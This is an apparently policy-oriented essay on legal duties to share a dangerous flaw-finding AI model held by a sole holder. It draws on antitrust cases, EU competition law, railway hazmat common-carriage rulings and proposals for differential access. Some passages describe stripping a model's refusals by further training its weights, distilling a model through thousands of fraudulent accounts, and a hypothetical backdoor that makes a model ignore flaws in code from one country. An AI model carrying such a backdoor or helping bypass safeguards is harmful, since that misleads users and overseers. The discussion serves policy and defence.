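In *Otter Tail* (1973), the facility was a network of power lines. Several towns wanted to replace the Otter Tail Power Company with their own local electricity services. The company refused to sell them wholesale power or to carry power to them from other suppliers. The Supreme Court held that these refusals violated the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, even though Otter Tail was already a regulated utility.

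The usual test comes from *MCI v. AT&T* (1983), in which a federal appeals court considered AT&T's refusal to connect a competitor, MCI, to its local telephone networks. A firm that demands access has to show that:

- a monopolist controls the essential facility;
- a competitor cannot practically or reasonably duplicate it;
- the monopolist has denied the competitor the use of it;
- providing it is feasible.

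According to Guggenberger, the same court later held that the feasibility requirement covers every legitimate business reason for a refusal. Concern about dangerous customers would very likely qualify.

The Supreme Court then greatly weakened the essential-facilities doctrine in *Trinko* (2004). A 1996 statute required the telephone company Verizon to share parts of its network with competitors, and a customer of one competitor complained that Verizon was handling competitors' orders badly. The Court rejected the antitrust claim. It distinguished a 1985 case in which an Aspen ski company had refused to supply a competitor even at the price it charged the public. Verizon did not sell the disputed parts of its network to the public and shared them only because the law required it. The Court also described the essential-facilities doctrine as "crafted by some lower courts" and declined to adopt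 or reject it.

Most lower courts responded by asking plaintiffs for proof they could rarely supply. Hovenkamp found in *The Antitrust Duty to Deal in the Age of Big Tech* that no plaintiff had won such a case between *Trinko* and 2022.

A holder that has never sold access to its model looks more like Verizon than like the ski company in *Aspen Skiing*. An access statute might not make an antitrust claim easier either. In *Verizon Communications, Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004), the U.S. Supreme Court reasoned that the essential-facilities doctrine serves no purpose where a statute already provides access, and that antitrust is less useful where a regulator is already at work. If Congress passed a weak access law, it might therefore damage excluded firms' antitrust claims.

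### Bronner, Slovak Telekom and Android Auto

European Union law forbids dominant companies from abusing their position, and refusing access can be an abuse. The traditional test is strict. In *Bronner* (1998), the publisher of a small Austrian newspaper wanted a much larger publisher to deliver it to readers' homes. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that a refusal is abusive only if it is likely to eliminate all competition from the applicant, has no objective justification, and concerns a service that the applicant cannot do without. The smaller publisher lost because it could send its newspaper by post or sell it in shops and kiosks.

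The Court has since required applicants to meet these conditions in fewer cases. In *Slovak Telekom* (2021), a former state monopoly already had a legal duty to let competitors use its lines into customers' homes, but it offered access on unfair terms. The Court held that the European Commission did not have to prove that the lines were indispensable, because the company was already legally required to share them. A European access statute could therefore strengthen a later competition case, whereas in the United States after *Trinko* it would probably have nearly the opposite effect.

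In the Android Auto case, the Court relaxed the test for some companies that had no prior duty to share. The energy company Enel had an app, JuicePass, that helped drivers find and book charging stations. Enel asked Google to make the app work with Android Auto, which puts phone apps on a car's screen. Google refused, and the Italian competition authority fined it more than €102 million. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025) explains that such a refusal can be abusive even if the app could succeed without the platform, provided that the platform makes the app more attractive and was not developed solely for its owner's business.

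Google could still refuse if access was technically impossible or would compromise the platform's security or integrity. Otherwise, it had to develop what the app needed within a reasonable time, but could ask for appropriate payment. An Italian appeal court later confirmed the decision against Google, according to Conventus Law's *The Administrative Court of Appeal has confirmed the AGCM's decision*.

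If a sole holder built its model only for its own use, an applicant for access would probably have to meet the *Bronner* conditions. The easier test might apply if the holder meant outsiders to use the model from the start, or had already let some in. Vandenborre, Frese and colleagues (2025), in *CJEU Ruling Supports Third-Party Access to Dominant Digital Platforms*, conclude that a dominant company which opens an asset to others and later hinders some of them is probably breaking the law. It is uncertain whether courts would extend this from apps on a car screen to direct use of a dangerous model.

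Zapata Sevilla, in *General-Purpose AI Models as Essential Inputs in Downstream Markets*, argued in 2024 that anyone demanding access to a general-purpose model should have to meet a strict standard. He worried that forced sharing would discourage companies from investing in new models. This concern is weaker for a holder that the law protects from all competition, because that protection already rewards investment. He also noted that the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law for the largest online platforms, does not list such models among the services it covers.

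### A security firm that the holder refuses

Suppose that a small firm tests its clients' software for flaws. It applies to use the sole holder's flaw-finding model through the holder's servers. The holder sells a testing service of its own, and refuses. The requirements in *MCI* would produce roughly this argument:

| Requirement | The firm's case | The holder's likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| A monopolist controls the facility | Nobody else may have a model this capable | Human testers and weaker downloadable models also find flaws, so it has no monopoly on finding them |
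| A competitor cannot duplicate it | The law forbids the firm to build its own | None, if the ban covers this capability |
| The monopolist has denied its use | The holder rejected the application | The firm can buy test results like any other customer |
| Access is feasible | The holder already lets other organisations use the model | This firm might misuse the model or let an attacker in |

The firm has a decent case on the first three requirements. The ban makes the second unusually easy to show, since most applicants have to argue about whether they could afford to build their own facility. Buying results from the holder is also a poor substitute for access when the firm's business is producing those results.

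The security firm would probably still lose in an American court. Hovenkamp thinks that courts should treat firms like this one more generously. His example is a company that owns the only satellites providing fast internet in rural areas. The company protects the monopoly it built if it refuses to let another internet provider use the satellites, but it uses that monopoly to take over a separate market if it blocks other companies' telephone services from its network. Making it carry those telephone services would leave its satellite monopoly intact, so this would discourage companies from launching satellites less than making it share with another internet provider would. The security firm is like the telephone companies, because it wants to sell testing and would leave the holder's monopoly on the model alone. But American courts apply the same nearly impossible standard to both kinds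 of refusal. The firm would have its best chance if the holder sold access to other testers at a published price and refused to sell to this firm at the same price, as the ski company in Aspen did.

In Europe, the firm might fail under *Bronner*, because testers who rely on human skill and weaker models could stay in business for some time. It would do better under the Android Auto judgment, in which the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted that a refusal can harm competition even when the refused company and its competitors keep growing.

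The holder could also argue that safety objectively justified refusing access. The exception in the Android Auto judgment concerns harm to the platform, whereas the holder would mainly worry that a customer might attack strangers' networks. European judges have been sceptical of safety arguments. In a 1991 case, the toolmaker Hilti claimed that other companies' nails were dangerous in its nail guns, and the court replied that dealing with unsafe products was the job of the public authorities. A sole holder would have a stronger argument than Hilti, because the authorities would have created its monopoly to keep the capability away from dangerous users.

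The holder might sincerely believe its safety argument and still benefit from it. Google first told Enel that Android Auto was open only to media and messaging apps, and later cited security and limited resources. A court would be right to give less weight to a danger that the holder mentioned only after the firm seeking access complained. But judges without technical expertise would be reluctant to overrule a holder that gave a plausible reason to distrust that particular firm.

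Even a successful claim for access might be decided too late. Enel launched JuicePass in 2018, but the Court of Justice did not rule until February 2025. ENISA's five-month wait for Mythos 5 was long enough for a newer version to appear.

### Excluded parties that do not compete

American refusal-to-deal cases require the plaintiff to compete with the defendant. The security firm meets that requirement because it competes with the holder. A national cybersecurity agency that wants to check its country's power grid is not in a market, and neither is an academic who wants to study how the model behaves and publish the results.

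An academic might try to get round this by founding a company, and a government could apply through a state-owned security firm, but both routes would be awkward because neither wants access for commercial reasons. European law also forbids a dominant company from imposing unfair prices or terms on its customers, so a hospital that already had access could complain about the price. It would find it much harder to get an order requiring the holder to supply it.

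Common carriage protects more people than competition law because it covers ordinary customers, such as an innkeeper's guests. But it applies only to a holder that has offered its service to the public. Competition law can sometimes apply without such an offer, but it does little for people who are not the holder's competitors. So neither protects a researcher who is refused access by a holder that keeps its model in-house.

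Competition law also applies mainly to businesses, so even the security firm might have no claim if the sole holder were a defence ministry or an international body created by treaty.

### What a statute or treaty would have to define

An excluded party would therefore need a new statute or treaty. The Illinois warehouse law is a useful model because it left little to dispute. It covered elevators that mixed different owners' grain in cities of at least 100,000 people, so nobody had to prove that a particular elevator was a monopoly. Operators had to obtain a licence, post a $10,000 bond, publish their prices every January and charge everyone the same. The state constitution also required a weekly sworn statement of the grain in store and gave grain owners the right to inspect their grain.

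An access law would need a similarly clear trigger. It could apply to any body with an exclusive legal right to a capability, or to any body whose model passes a stated test that no other available model passes. Either trigger would cover a holder that never offers the capability to the public. The law would also have to prevent the holder from ending the duty by withdrawing the service. It should define the capability by what a model can do, because a duty to supply a named version would soon be out of date.

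The law would have to state who can claim access, including states and researchers that do not compete with the holder, what they can claim, the grounds for refusal, and who must prove them. Carriers of hazardous goods already have a duty to serve that is qualified by safety rules, so danger alone does not rule out such a duty. The law would also have to set rules on price, provide a body to hear complaints, and require rulings within weeks, since a ruling after six years would be useless. In the United States, the statute would need strong remedies of its own, because after *Trinko* an excluded firm could not count on antitrust law to supply remedies the statute lacked.

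A duty to serve would also need an end date or a regular review. Goldstein and Salib quote a regulation textbook's warning that the rules for a natural monopoly often outlive the monopoly. If downloadable models caught up with the holder's, anyone could use the capability without asking the holder, and a duty to screen applicants and review prices would have little purpose.

A statute could protect domestic customers reasonably well, but foreign ones would depend on a legislature that does not answer to them. Waite wrote in *Munn* that such rules can change "at the will, or even at the whim, of the legislature". He expected people mistreated by a legislature to seek their remedy by voting, which a foreign government cannot do. A foreign government would need a treaty, or some other commitment that the holder's own government could not simply repeal.

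## What would have to be shared: weights, queries or results

An access law has to specify what an excluded party can claim. "Access to the model" could mean a copy of the model, an account for sending it queries, or a list of repairs that the holder produced with it. If the law doesn't specify which, a holder could comply by sending repairs to someone who needed to query the model.

Suppose a bank in an excluded country wants its payment system checked for flaws before thieves find them. The system combines the bank's own code with open-source components that thousands of other companies use. The table lists the forms of access that could help, starting with the one that gives the bank the most freedom.

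| Form of access | What the bank gets | Where the model runs | What the holder can later withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the weights | The model itself | The bank's computers | Only newer versions |
| Unrestricted queries | Answers to any request | The holder's servers | All further use |
| Screened access | Answers to permitted requests | The holder's servers | All further use |
| Results-only service | A list of flaws and repairs | The holder's servers | Future scans |
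| Money or published findings | Funds, or repairs to widely used software | The holder's servers | Future payments and publications |

### A copy of the weights

With a copy of the weights, the bank could run the model on its own computers. Nobody outside the bank would see its code, and the holder could not cut it off. But the bank would need expensive hardware and skilled staff, and its copy would gradually fall behind the holder's newer versions.

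The bank could also change the model. Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can train a model further and remove the refusals. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, gives the example of WormGPT, a tool for criminals. Its maker claimed to have trained a freely downloadable model on data about malicious software.

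Even an honest bank might lose control of its copy. In February 2023 Meta gave its model LLaMA to approved researchers, and the complete model soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. The bank's government might also order it to hand the copy over. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) warn in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* that some kinds of access become practically impossible to restrict or recall once they have spread widely, and this applies most clearly to copies of the weights.

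If the holder had to share the model's weights, it would no longer be the sole holder. Sharing them would also defeat a ban on others building a capability considered too dangerous for them to have, and there would be little reason for such a ban if the weights were safe to share.

### Queries, with and without a screen

The bank could do nearly as much without a copy of the weights. Its programmers would send code and questions to the model on the holder's servers. They could submit one part of the payment system at a time, with the bank's name removed. They could ask for a working attack to confirm a suspected flaw, and then for a repair. If queries were unrestricted, they could also ask how to break into another bank.

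The holder would keep the weights and could cut off the bank's access within minutes, but an attack might be over by then. If queries were unrestricted, every customer would have most of the dangerous capability, so the holder's sole possession of the model would do little to protect anyone.

Screened access deals with part of this problem. The holder would confirm the bank's identity and find out which employees would use the model. It would then permit certain tasks, such as testing the bank's own software, block others with automatic filters, and record what each employee asked. Hurel and colleagues cite OpenAI's vetting programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, which works broadly like this. Deciding who should pass the screening is harder than working out how to do it.

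The bank would lose little for its own purposes, because it could still tell the model to attack a test copy of its payment system. But an attack that proves that a widely used component has a flaw would also work against other banks that use that component, so filters cannot always separate defensive from offensive use. The holder therefore has to monitor use, and its records would contain some of the bank's code and weaknesses.

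A thief who stole an employee's login would get the bank's permissions. In 2025 attackers stole the digital keys that linked a chatbot called Drift to companies' Salesforce accounts, and copied large amounts of customer data. Hurel and colleagues recommend hardware security keys, logins that expire and reviews of query patterns. Expiry alone would not be enough, because a week-long login would leave ample time for an attack like those in the British tests.

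### Copying a model through its answers

Someone without the weights may still be able to build a rival model through *distillation*. A developer sends a strong model many questions, collects the answers, and trains a weaker "student" model to produce similar ones. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, distilled Claude without permission, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with it. That averages roughly 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so many of the accounts may have looked ordinary on their own.

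On 8 September 2026 three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, made similar accusations against China-based companies. Financial Express' *What is AI distillation* reports that China called the claims "unfounded accusations" and said distillation was common across the industry. The accusers have commercial and strategic interests in the dispute, and the number of exchanges does not show how much the student models learned, but nobody disputes that the method works. Anthropic says distilled copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, which would matter a great deal for a model that can break into networks.

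A holder could not prevent copying just by screening its customers. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) describes foreign buyers acquiring logs of other people's conversations from legitimate accounts. Even if our bank passed every check, one of its contractors could sell its logs.

Copying a sole holder's model, however, would probably be harder than copying Claude. The later attacks Anthropic reported, by seven laboratories, targeted models available to the general public. A restricted model would have fewer users, and the holder could watch them more closely. The copier would also need computing power and a reasonably good model of its own, which a bank lacks but a state-backed laboratory might have. A model trained on another's outputs also tends to remain somewhat weaker than the original, so this kind of copying,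 called distillation, seems more likely to shorten the holder's lead than to end it at once.

Common carriage could make the problem worse. A telephone company with a duty to carry calls can't refuse a caller for setting up a competing business. If an access law adopted this principle, customers could claim a right to train models on answers they had paid for. The law would have to expressly forbid this training and let the holder look for signs of it.

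### A results-only service

With a results-only service, the bank would upload its payment system's code, and its programmers would test and install the repairs that came back. No bank employee could tell the model to attack anything. Most banks would probably want this arrangement anyway, since few have staff who could make good use of direct access.

The service would protect the bank without giving it an offensive tool, with the small exception that a description of a flaw in an open-source component would show the bank how to attack any company that had not yet fixed the flaw. The holder could reduce this danger by getting the component's maintainers to fix the flaw before telling customers about it. It could also scan only code that the customer owned, as Anthropic's scanning service does, but then someone else would have to ask for shared components to be scanned.

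Distillation would also be harder, because the bank would see the flaws and repairs but not how the model found them, and it could not ask follow-up questions. A large collection of flaws and repairs might still help train a rival, but the holder would keep exclusive control over the model and its use.

If the holder shared only results, the bank would have to give it the complete code, and the holder would also have a list of ways to break it. With queries, the bank could send fragments and draw its own conclusions. Thieves who broke into the holder's network, or the holder's government if it demanded the list, would know where to attack. India's CERT-In limited its use of Mythos to small experiments because of a similar worry about sensitive data. A scan of the code would also miss mistakes in how the bank had set up its computers. To find those, the holder would need access to the bank's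 live network to test it.

The bank would also have to trust the list. If the list omitted a flaw, the bank could not easily tell whether the model had overlooked it or the holder had concealed it, perhaps for an intelligence agency. The bank could plant known flaws in its code and count how many the service found. This would measure the scan's general quality, but a holder that hid one valuable flaw would still pass. Human testers or a weaker downloadable model could review the suggested repairs and might catch clumsy sabotage.

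### Money or published findings

The holder could also let nobody else use the model and share only what it earned or discovered. Dennis and colleagues discuss the Windfall Clause, a proposal for AI companies to promise in advance to donate part of their profits above a very high threshold. They also consider a global fund that companies and the leading AI states would pay for. An advantage of sharing money is that recipients can spend it on whatever they need most.

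The bank's government could use such a fund to hire human testers, but it could not buy a comparable scan if the only holder refused to sell one. The money also might not arrive. Dennis and colleagues note that in 2023 only five of 31 wealthy countries exceeded the United Nations target of giving 0.7% of national income in foreign aid.

Published findings would help the bank more directly because, as with the OpenBSD repair, it could install fixes for its open-source components without applying for anything or revealing any code. Mistakes in the bank's own code would remain. Attackers could also compare the old and new versions of a component to work out what the flaw had been. A bank that took three months to install updates might be in more danger during those months than before the fix was published.

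### Researchers need to see more than customers do

The bank mostly needs good answers to use a model safely, but a researcher who wants to know whether the model is safe also has to find out what it might do in situations that have not yet arisen. For example, somebody might have secretly trained it to ignore certain flaws whenever the code came from a particular country. Researchers could send thousands of ordinary queries without finding such a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that only a specific trigger sets off. They would have a better chance if they could examine the model's internal calculations.

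Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues propose three levels of access for outside evaluators in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026). They surveyed public evaluation reports and earlier research, consulted experts, and interpreted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for signatories to provide "appropriate" access but does not define the term exactly.

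At the first level, AL1, evaluators send queries and receive basic information, such as which dangerous topics the training data covered. At AL2 they can also train the model on their own data, see the model's probability for each possible next token, and learn in detail how the company tested it. At AL3 they can read and alter the model's internal calculations, study the company's full test reports, and examine a breakdown of the training data.

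Charnock and colleagues suggest that AL1 may be enough for minor updates and low-risk models, and AL2 for significant jumps in capability. AL3 might suit still larger jumps, where the decision to release a model depends on the evaluation. They call AL2 "clearly within reach" for leading companies. This is plausible because companies had already provided many parts of it at various times, though possibly no single company had provided all of it. Charnock and colleagues found no case of outside evaluators using the deepest methods on a closed model, but they relied on public information and may have missed private arrangements.

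Evaluators also need time. Under the EU code, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations, but the UK's AI Security Institute and the evaluation company Apollo Research had a week or less with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In that time, evaluators can find obvious problems but usually cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones. A researcher with deep access could still fail to find the backdoor because the deadline was too short.

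Even AL1 is risky, because it includes versions of the model that haven't been trained to refuse harmful requests and lets evaluators switch off the filters. Evaluators need this access to find out what the model can do, but a malicious evaluator could use it to plan a cyberattack. For a dangerous model, AL1 is closer to unrestricted queries than to the screened access the bank would get, so the holder would have reason to check researchers more carefully than ordinary customers.

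Deeper access need not create a second holder, because evaluators can examine and even alter the model through the holder's servers or at its offices without receiving a copy of the weights. But the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens can reveal details of its design, and documents about its training could help a foreign laboratory build its own model. A guarantee of researcher access would have to cover these documents separately from the model.

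### Which access creates which risk

Hurel and colleagues compared the dangers in an "access–risk matrix". They developed it through three online workshops between October and December 2025 and consultations with individual specialists, involving 39 experts in all. Google supported the project. The experts considered independent evaluators of closed models, and they rated a risk high if a kind of access was a main way of carrying out an attack, medium if it helped substantially, and low if it contributed only indirectly. These are some of the ratings:

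| Kind of access | Theft of the model | Learning how to rebuild it | Tampering with it | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending queries | Medium | Low | Not applicable | High | Low |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Medium | Not applicable | Medium | High |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | Not applicable | High | High | Medium |
| Seeing training data | Not applicable | High | Medium | Low | High |
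| Seeing evaluation data and results | Not applicable | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

The experts judged permission to change a model's internals the most dangerous kind of access overall, because a change can affect everyone who later uses the model, whereas someone who tricks the model into ignoring its safeguards affects only their own session. They rated queries among the least dangerous kinds, but still with a medium risk of theft because of distillation.

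The ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative. They are also a poor guide to how much harm would follow. A stolen login would be far more serious if the model could take over company networks than if it mainly wrote marketing copy. The matrix does not cover a results-only service, so it cannot show how much safer the bank's scan would be than screened access.

Hurel and colleagues recommend that companies, evaluators and governments agree on common terms, adopt shared standards for granting, monitoring and ending access, and revise the matrix as they learn from real incidents. Their report adopts the three access levels from Charnock and colleagues but moves evaluators' access to the model's raw reasoning from AL1 to AL2. If a law promised researchers "AL1 access", it would therefore be unclear whether they could read that reasoning. A safer law would list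 what researchers may see and do.

### Safer access makes the bank more dependent

The forms of access that best protect the public from misuse by the bank also leave the bank most dependent on the holder. If the holder stopped serving it, the bank could keep running the model if it had a copy of the weights. With screened access, it would lose the model but keep what its staff had learned by using it. With a results-only service, it would have only its latest report, which would become less useful each time its programmers changed the payment system.

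Governments could exploit this dependence. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful states could use the sharing of AI's benefits to push weaker states into policies against their interests. If one foreign holder scanned every bank in a country, that country's government might hesitate to oppose the holder's government in a trade dispute. Such dependence may be objectionable even if nobody exploits it, but that is a separate moral question.

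A secure enclave could remove some of the bank's exposure. It is a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner should not be able to read. The bank could send its code to an enclave on the holder's servers and get the results back without showing the code to the holder. Charnock and colleagues think that tools of this kind will probably need to become more efficient at large computations before people can rely on them widely. An enclave would not stop the holder from switching off the server, and it would make misuse harder to detect, because a thief could submit stolen code and the holder would not see whose it was.

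## Serving all comers when some are dangerous

A duty to serve everyone would force the sole holder to serve the people its monopoly is meant to exclude. American railways once made a similar complaint about their legal duty to carry whatever customers brought, which included nuclear waste and poison gas. Regulators and courts enforced the duty anyway, and parts of their reasoning would apply to AI.

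### Spent nuclear fuel

In the 1970s, twenty-two railways in the eastern United States carried used fuel and other waste from nuclear reactors only under private contracts. They saw a published price as a general offer to carry this cargo, so they published none, a practice known as flagging out. A typical contract let the railway stop the service at will and limited what it would pay after an accident. It also required special trains of fewer than five cars, which moved slowly along chosen routes.

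After a federal energy agency and several power companies complained, the Interstate Commerce Commission, which then regulated railways, ordered the railways to publish reasonable prices. The railways asked a federal appeals court to overturn the order, but Judge Peck (1979) upheld it in *The Akron, Canton & Youngstown Railroad Company v. Interstate Commerce Commission*.

The railways had argued that they were common carriers for other freight but private carriers for nuclear material, since they had never offered to carry it for the public. The court replied that a common carrier cannot escape its statutory duties by calling itself a private one. These railways had carried the material for years, the country still needed the service, and the statute had widened their duties beyond those of the old common law. An access statute could likewise prevent an AI company from avoiding its duties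 by serving outsiders only under private contracts.

The railways also argued that the cargo was too dangerous for them to carry, and even cited their own "lamentably poor" safety records. But the Commission had found that trucks would be worse because they would need more journeys to move the same waste, which meant more chances of an accident and more radiation exposure for workers and the public.

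The court left it to the Department of Transportation and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had rules for nuclear material, to decide whether it was safe enough to move at all. A railway that thought those rules too weak could tell the two agencies, though none of the twenty-two railways had commented on them. It could not refuse cargo that met the rules. It could ask for stricter conditions, such as special trains, if it showed they were reasonable given its track, its safety record and the number of people living nearby. When the railways finally published prices, they based them on special trains, and the dispute went back to court.

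### Chlorine through the cities

Chlorine purifies drinking water, but it is a heavy gas that collects in low places and can kill people who breathe it. The Federal Register (2009) records that a customer asked the Union Pacific railway for prices to carry chlorine from Utah to four places in Texas and Louisiana. The journeys would average 1,900 miles and pass through two areas that the government considered likely terrorist targets. Union Pacific declined to quote a price, arguing that the risk was unnecessary because plenty of chlorine was for sale within 300 miles of each place, and that government agencies had asked it to find ways to reduce such shipments.

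Watson reports in *Shippers Oppose Petition By Union Pacific Seeking STB Permission to Decline Hazmat* that the Department of Transportation and the Transportation Security Administration both sided with the chemical shippers, and that only one other railway backed Union Pacific.

The Surface Transportation Board, the Commission's successor, ruled against the railway in June 2009. Chemical Facility Security News' *STB Decision on UP Petition* (2009) summarises the reasons. Union Pacific had not proved that the nearer supplies were adequate, and it had carried chlorine for the same customer to two of the four places in the previous two years. The security agency had told the Board that the risks were "appropriately mitigated", and the Board would not replace that judgment with its own. A railway that wanted stricter standards had to prove that the existing ones were inadequate.

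A railway that can't refuse a cargo may still charge more than shippers can afford. The Surface Transportation Board (2010) found that Union Pacific was charging a Utah producer unreasonably high rates to carry chlorine to two places in Arizona.

Two men wanted to run trains on about 800 feet of track in New Jersey without carrying gases that are toxic to breathe. They said that the insurance would cost too much. In *James Riffin v. Surface Transportation Board*, a federal appeals court upheld the Board's refusal to license them (Rogers, 2013). The judge reasoned that a request to carry a cargo is presumptively reasonable where agencies have comprehensive safety rules for it, and that financial hardship does not excuse the railway. The court decided only whether the Board's reading of the statute was permissible, not whether it was the best one.

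This division of labour would suit an AI access law fairly well. A safety agency would decide what is safe enough, and the holder would serve anyone who complied and have to justify any stricter rules of its own. But the railway rulings relied on detailed safety rules that already existed. Governments seem to have had no comparable rules for users of dangerous models in 2026, and until they did, a duty to serve would still depend on the holder's own opinion of each customer.

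### Who pays for an accident

The 2009 ruling did not decide who would pay if the chlorine escaped. In 2005, two trains collided at Graniteville, South Carolina, and chlorine from a tank car killed nine people.

American courts disagree about whether a railway must pay for an accident with dangerous cargo when it has not been careless. Some have excused railways because the law forced them to take the cargo, while others have made them pay because carrying it is exceptionally dangerous (Foland 2009, *Common Carriage and Liability in the Rail Transportation of Toxic Inhalation Hazard*). Foland, who used to work for the railway involved at Graniteville, thinks a railway should not bear the whole cost of an accident with cargo it could not refuse.

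Insurance covers only part of the potential damage. Mulvey and McBride (2020), in *Railroads' Common Carrier Obligation*, report that the largest railways buy between $1 billion and $1.5 billion of cover, while their trade association has estimated that a catastrophe could cost $5 billion. Union Pacific suggested that a release in a major city might cost tens or hundreds of billions. Smaller railways have much less cover. When an oil train destroyed about half of Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, in 2013, the damage came to several hundred million dollars. The railway had $25 million of insurance and filed for bankruptcy.

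The railways have tried to make their customers share the cost. After Graniteville they proposed that shippers pay 85% of the added insurance cost of carrying hazardous materials, but the Board declined. Union Pacific then required shippers of toxic gases to cover every liability that was not the railway's own fault. Chemical Facility Security News (2013) explains that the Board rejected this in 2013 because the clause also covered losses unrelated to the gas and small losses that the railway could insure itself. The ruling seemed to leave room for a narrower clause.

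The American Chemistry Council (2023), which speaks for the shippers, complains that railways are offloading risks they are best placed to reduce. The railways' trade association, the AAR, emphasises in *Freight Rail Hazmat Common Carrier Key Facts* how little railways control, since they usually don't own the tank cars or choose where a shipment begins and ends. Both sides have a point, because a leak can start with a badly maintained car or a badly driven train.

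A sole holder could face claims for harm done by a customer the law made it accept, such as an attack on a hospital. Making it liable for all harm its customers caused would encourage it to find excuses to refuse anyone doubtful, while full immunity would give it less reason to monitor them. A sensible compromise would protect the holder from claims for admitting a customer who met the legal criteria, but leave it liable for careless monitoring.

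Victims would still need another source of compensation, because the attacker may be bankrupt or impossible to find. The railways have pointed to the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, under which each nuclear power operator buys as much insurance as the market offers and the other operators contribute if an accident costs more. Liability is capped, though Congress has said it would be willing to add money. A sole holder has no fellow operators, so its customers or its government would have to fund any compensation beyond its insurance.

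### When the customer is the danger

Engineers understand the dangers of chlorine and can test a tank car in advance. The producer, the railway and the buyer all want the gas to arrive safely. A customer for a dangerous AI model, however, may intend harm, and an attacker can read the safety rules and prepare an application that meets them.

The railway cases therefore support a duty to serve everyone who meets a safety standard, but they don't show that a standard for people would work as well as one for tank cars.

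But common carriage never required identical treatment. An access law could allow for differences in risk much as electricity pricing allows for differences in cost. Two applicants would be similarly situated if they posed about the same risk under the same conditions of use. The holder would consider who each applicant is, how they have behaved, what work they want to do, how well they protect their logins, and how much damage someone could do with the access they want.

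For example, the holder could refuse to serve a water company until its staff stopped sharing one password. But it could not refuse a well-protected water company while serving a similar one owned by one of the holder's investors.

Applicants would have to know the criteria in advance, and the holder would have to give reasons for a refusal. To be useful, a reason must be something the applicant can act on, such as "your staff share a password" rather than "security concerns". The holder could publish what applicants must prove without revealing how it spots forged documents. Sometimes it could not safely give its reason, for instance if an intelligence agency had warned it that a firm was a front for criminals. Someone independent would then have to examine the evidence on the applicant's behalf.

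### Differential access

*Asymmetry by Design*, a think-tank paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes how developers could match access to risk. The strategy, which it calls *differential access*, is meant to give defenders better AI tools than attackers have. The paper offers developers three approaches.

| Approach | Capability | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Promote Access | Lower risk | Almost anyone, with extra encouragement for important defenders |
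| Manage Access | Medium risk | Approved users, with some defenders given priority |
| Deny by Default | Highest risk, comparable to the hacking abilities of a state | A few selected defenders |

Some defenders get the model even under Deny by Default, but applicants would have to justify their access. Under Promote Access, the holder would have to justify refusing them. A conventional duty to serve fits Promote Access much better.

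IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* describes how a developer would choose among the three approaches. The developer first tests what the model can do, including with additions others might make, and sets a goal, such as giving researchers an early chance to find flaws. It then rates possible defenders on whether they can use the model securely and on how much society or other defenders depend on them. Finally, it picks an approach and the controls to go with it.

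A power company with a good security team would do well in such a rating. A village clinic would probably do badly on both counts, even if it was honest and could not survive a serious attack. A common carrier could not turn the clinic away for being unimportant. Differential access gives nobody a right to the tool, though it may well put a scarce tool where it does the most good.

It also leaves the choice with the developer. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt argue in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* that developers know too little about national security threats to make that choice alone. They want the US government to negotiate agreements that guarantee federal agencies, contractors and critical infrastructure operators access to current and future models. They add that access is only a start, because a hospital that runs around the clock may be unable to install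 every patch even when someone finds the flaw. Their plan would help American hospitals, but foreign hospitals would be competing for access with customers chosen by the holder's own government.

In an essay published by Aspen Digital, a programme of the Aspen Institute, four Comcast employees writing in their own names argue for public, standard criteria for access. Comcast runs cable and other communications networks and might gain from wider access, but their argument does not depend on that. No developer knows all the equipment that power companies, banks and telephone networks use, so a developer that selects recipients privately will leave gaps. Those left out cannot tell whether the reason was risk, relevance or a lack of connections.

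The essay's proposal is based on coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which researchers report a software flaw privately and give the maker time to fix it before making it public. Before this became normal, researchers sometimes published flaws without warning, and companies often treated the researchers as attackers. The Comcast employees want similarly predictable rules on who is eligible for advanced models, what participants must do in return, in what order groups get access, who coordinates the process, and what happens to those who misuse their access.

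They think this needs neither heavy regulation nor a licensing system, which seems optimistic. A researcher could publish a flaw if the company ignored the report, which gave the company a reason to cooperate. If the holder refused an applicant in breach of its own criteria, the applicant would have no such leverage unless the law provided it.

### What a screen can and cannot do

Even fair criteria will produce mistakes. Suppose 10,000 people and organisations apply to use a model, 50 of them are malicious, and the holder's screening stops 90% of the malicious applicants but wrongly refuses 5% of the honest ones. The holder would then admit 5 malicious applicants and refuse about 500 honest ones.

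| | Honest | Malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 9,950 | 50 |
| Refused | About 498 | 45 |
| Admitted | About 9,452 | 5 |

About 92% of the applicants the holder refuses are honest. Honest applicants are so numerous that even a screen with a small error rate wrongly refuses more honest applicants than there are attackers. A refusal is therefore weak evidence that someone is dangerous, and the holder should not pass its list of refused applicants to banks or employers as a list of suspects.

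Whether to serve everyone who passes depends on how much good and harm the users do. If each honest user gains *b* and each malicious one causes harm *H*, the service is worthwhile when

9,452 × *b* > 5 × *H*

If each honest user gains $1 million, the total benefit is about $9.5 billion. If each malicious user causes $1 billion of harm, the total harm is $5 billion, and the service is worth having. If each causes $10 billion, the total is $50 billion, and the service should not exist in this form. The break-even point is about $1.9 billion of harm per malicious user.

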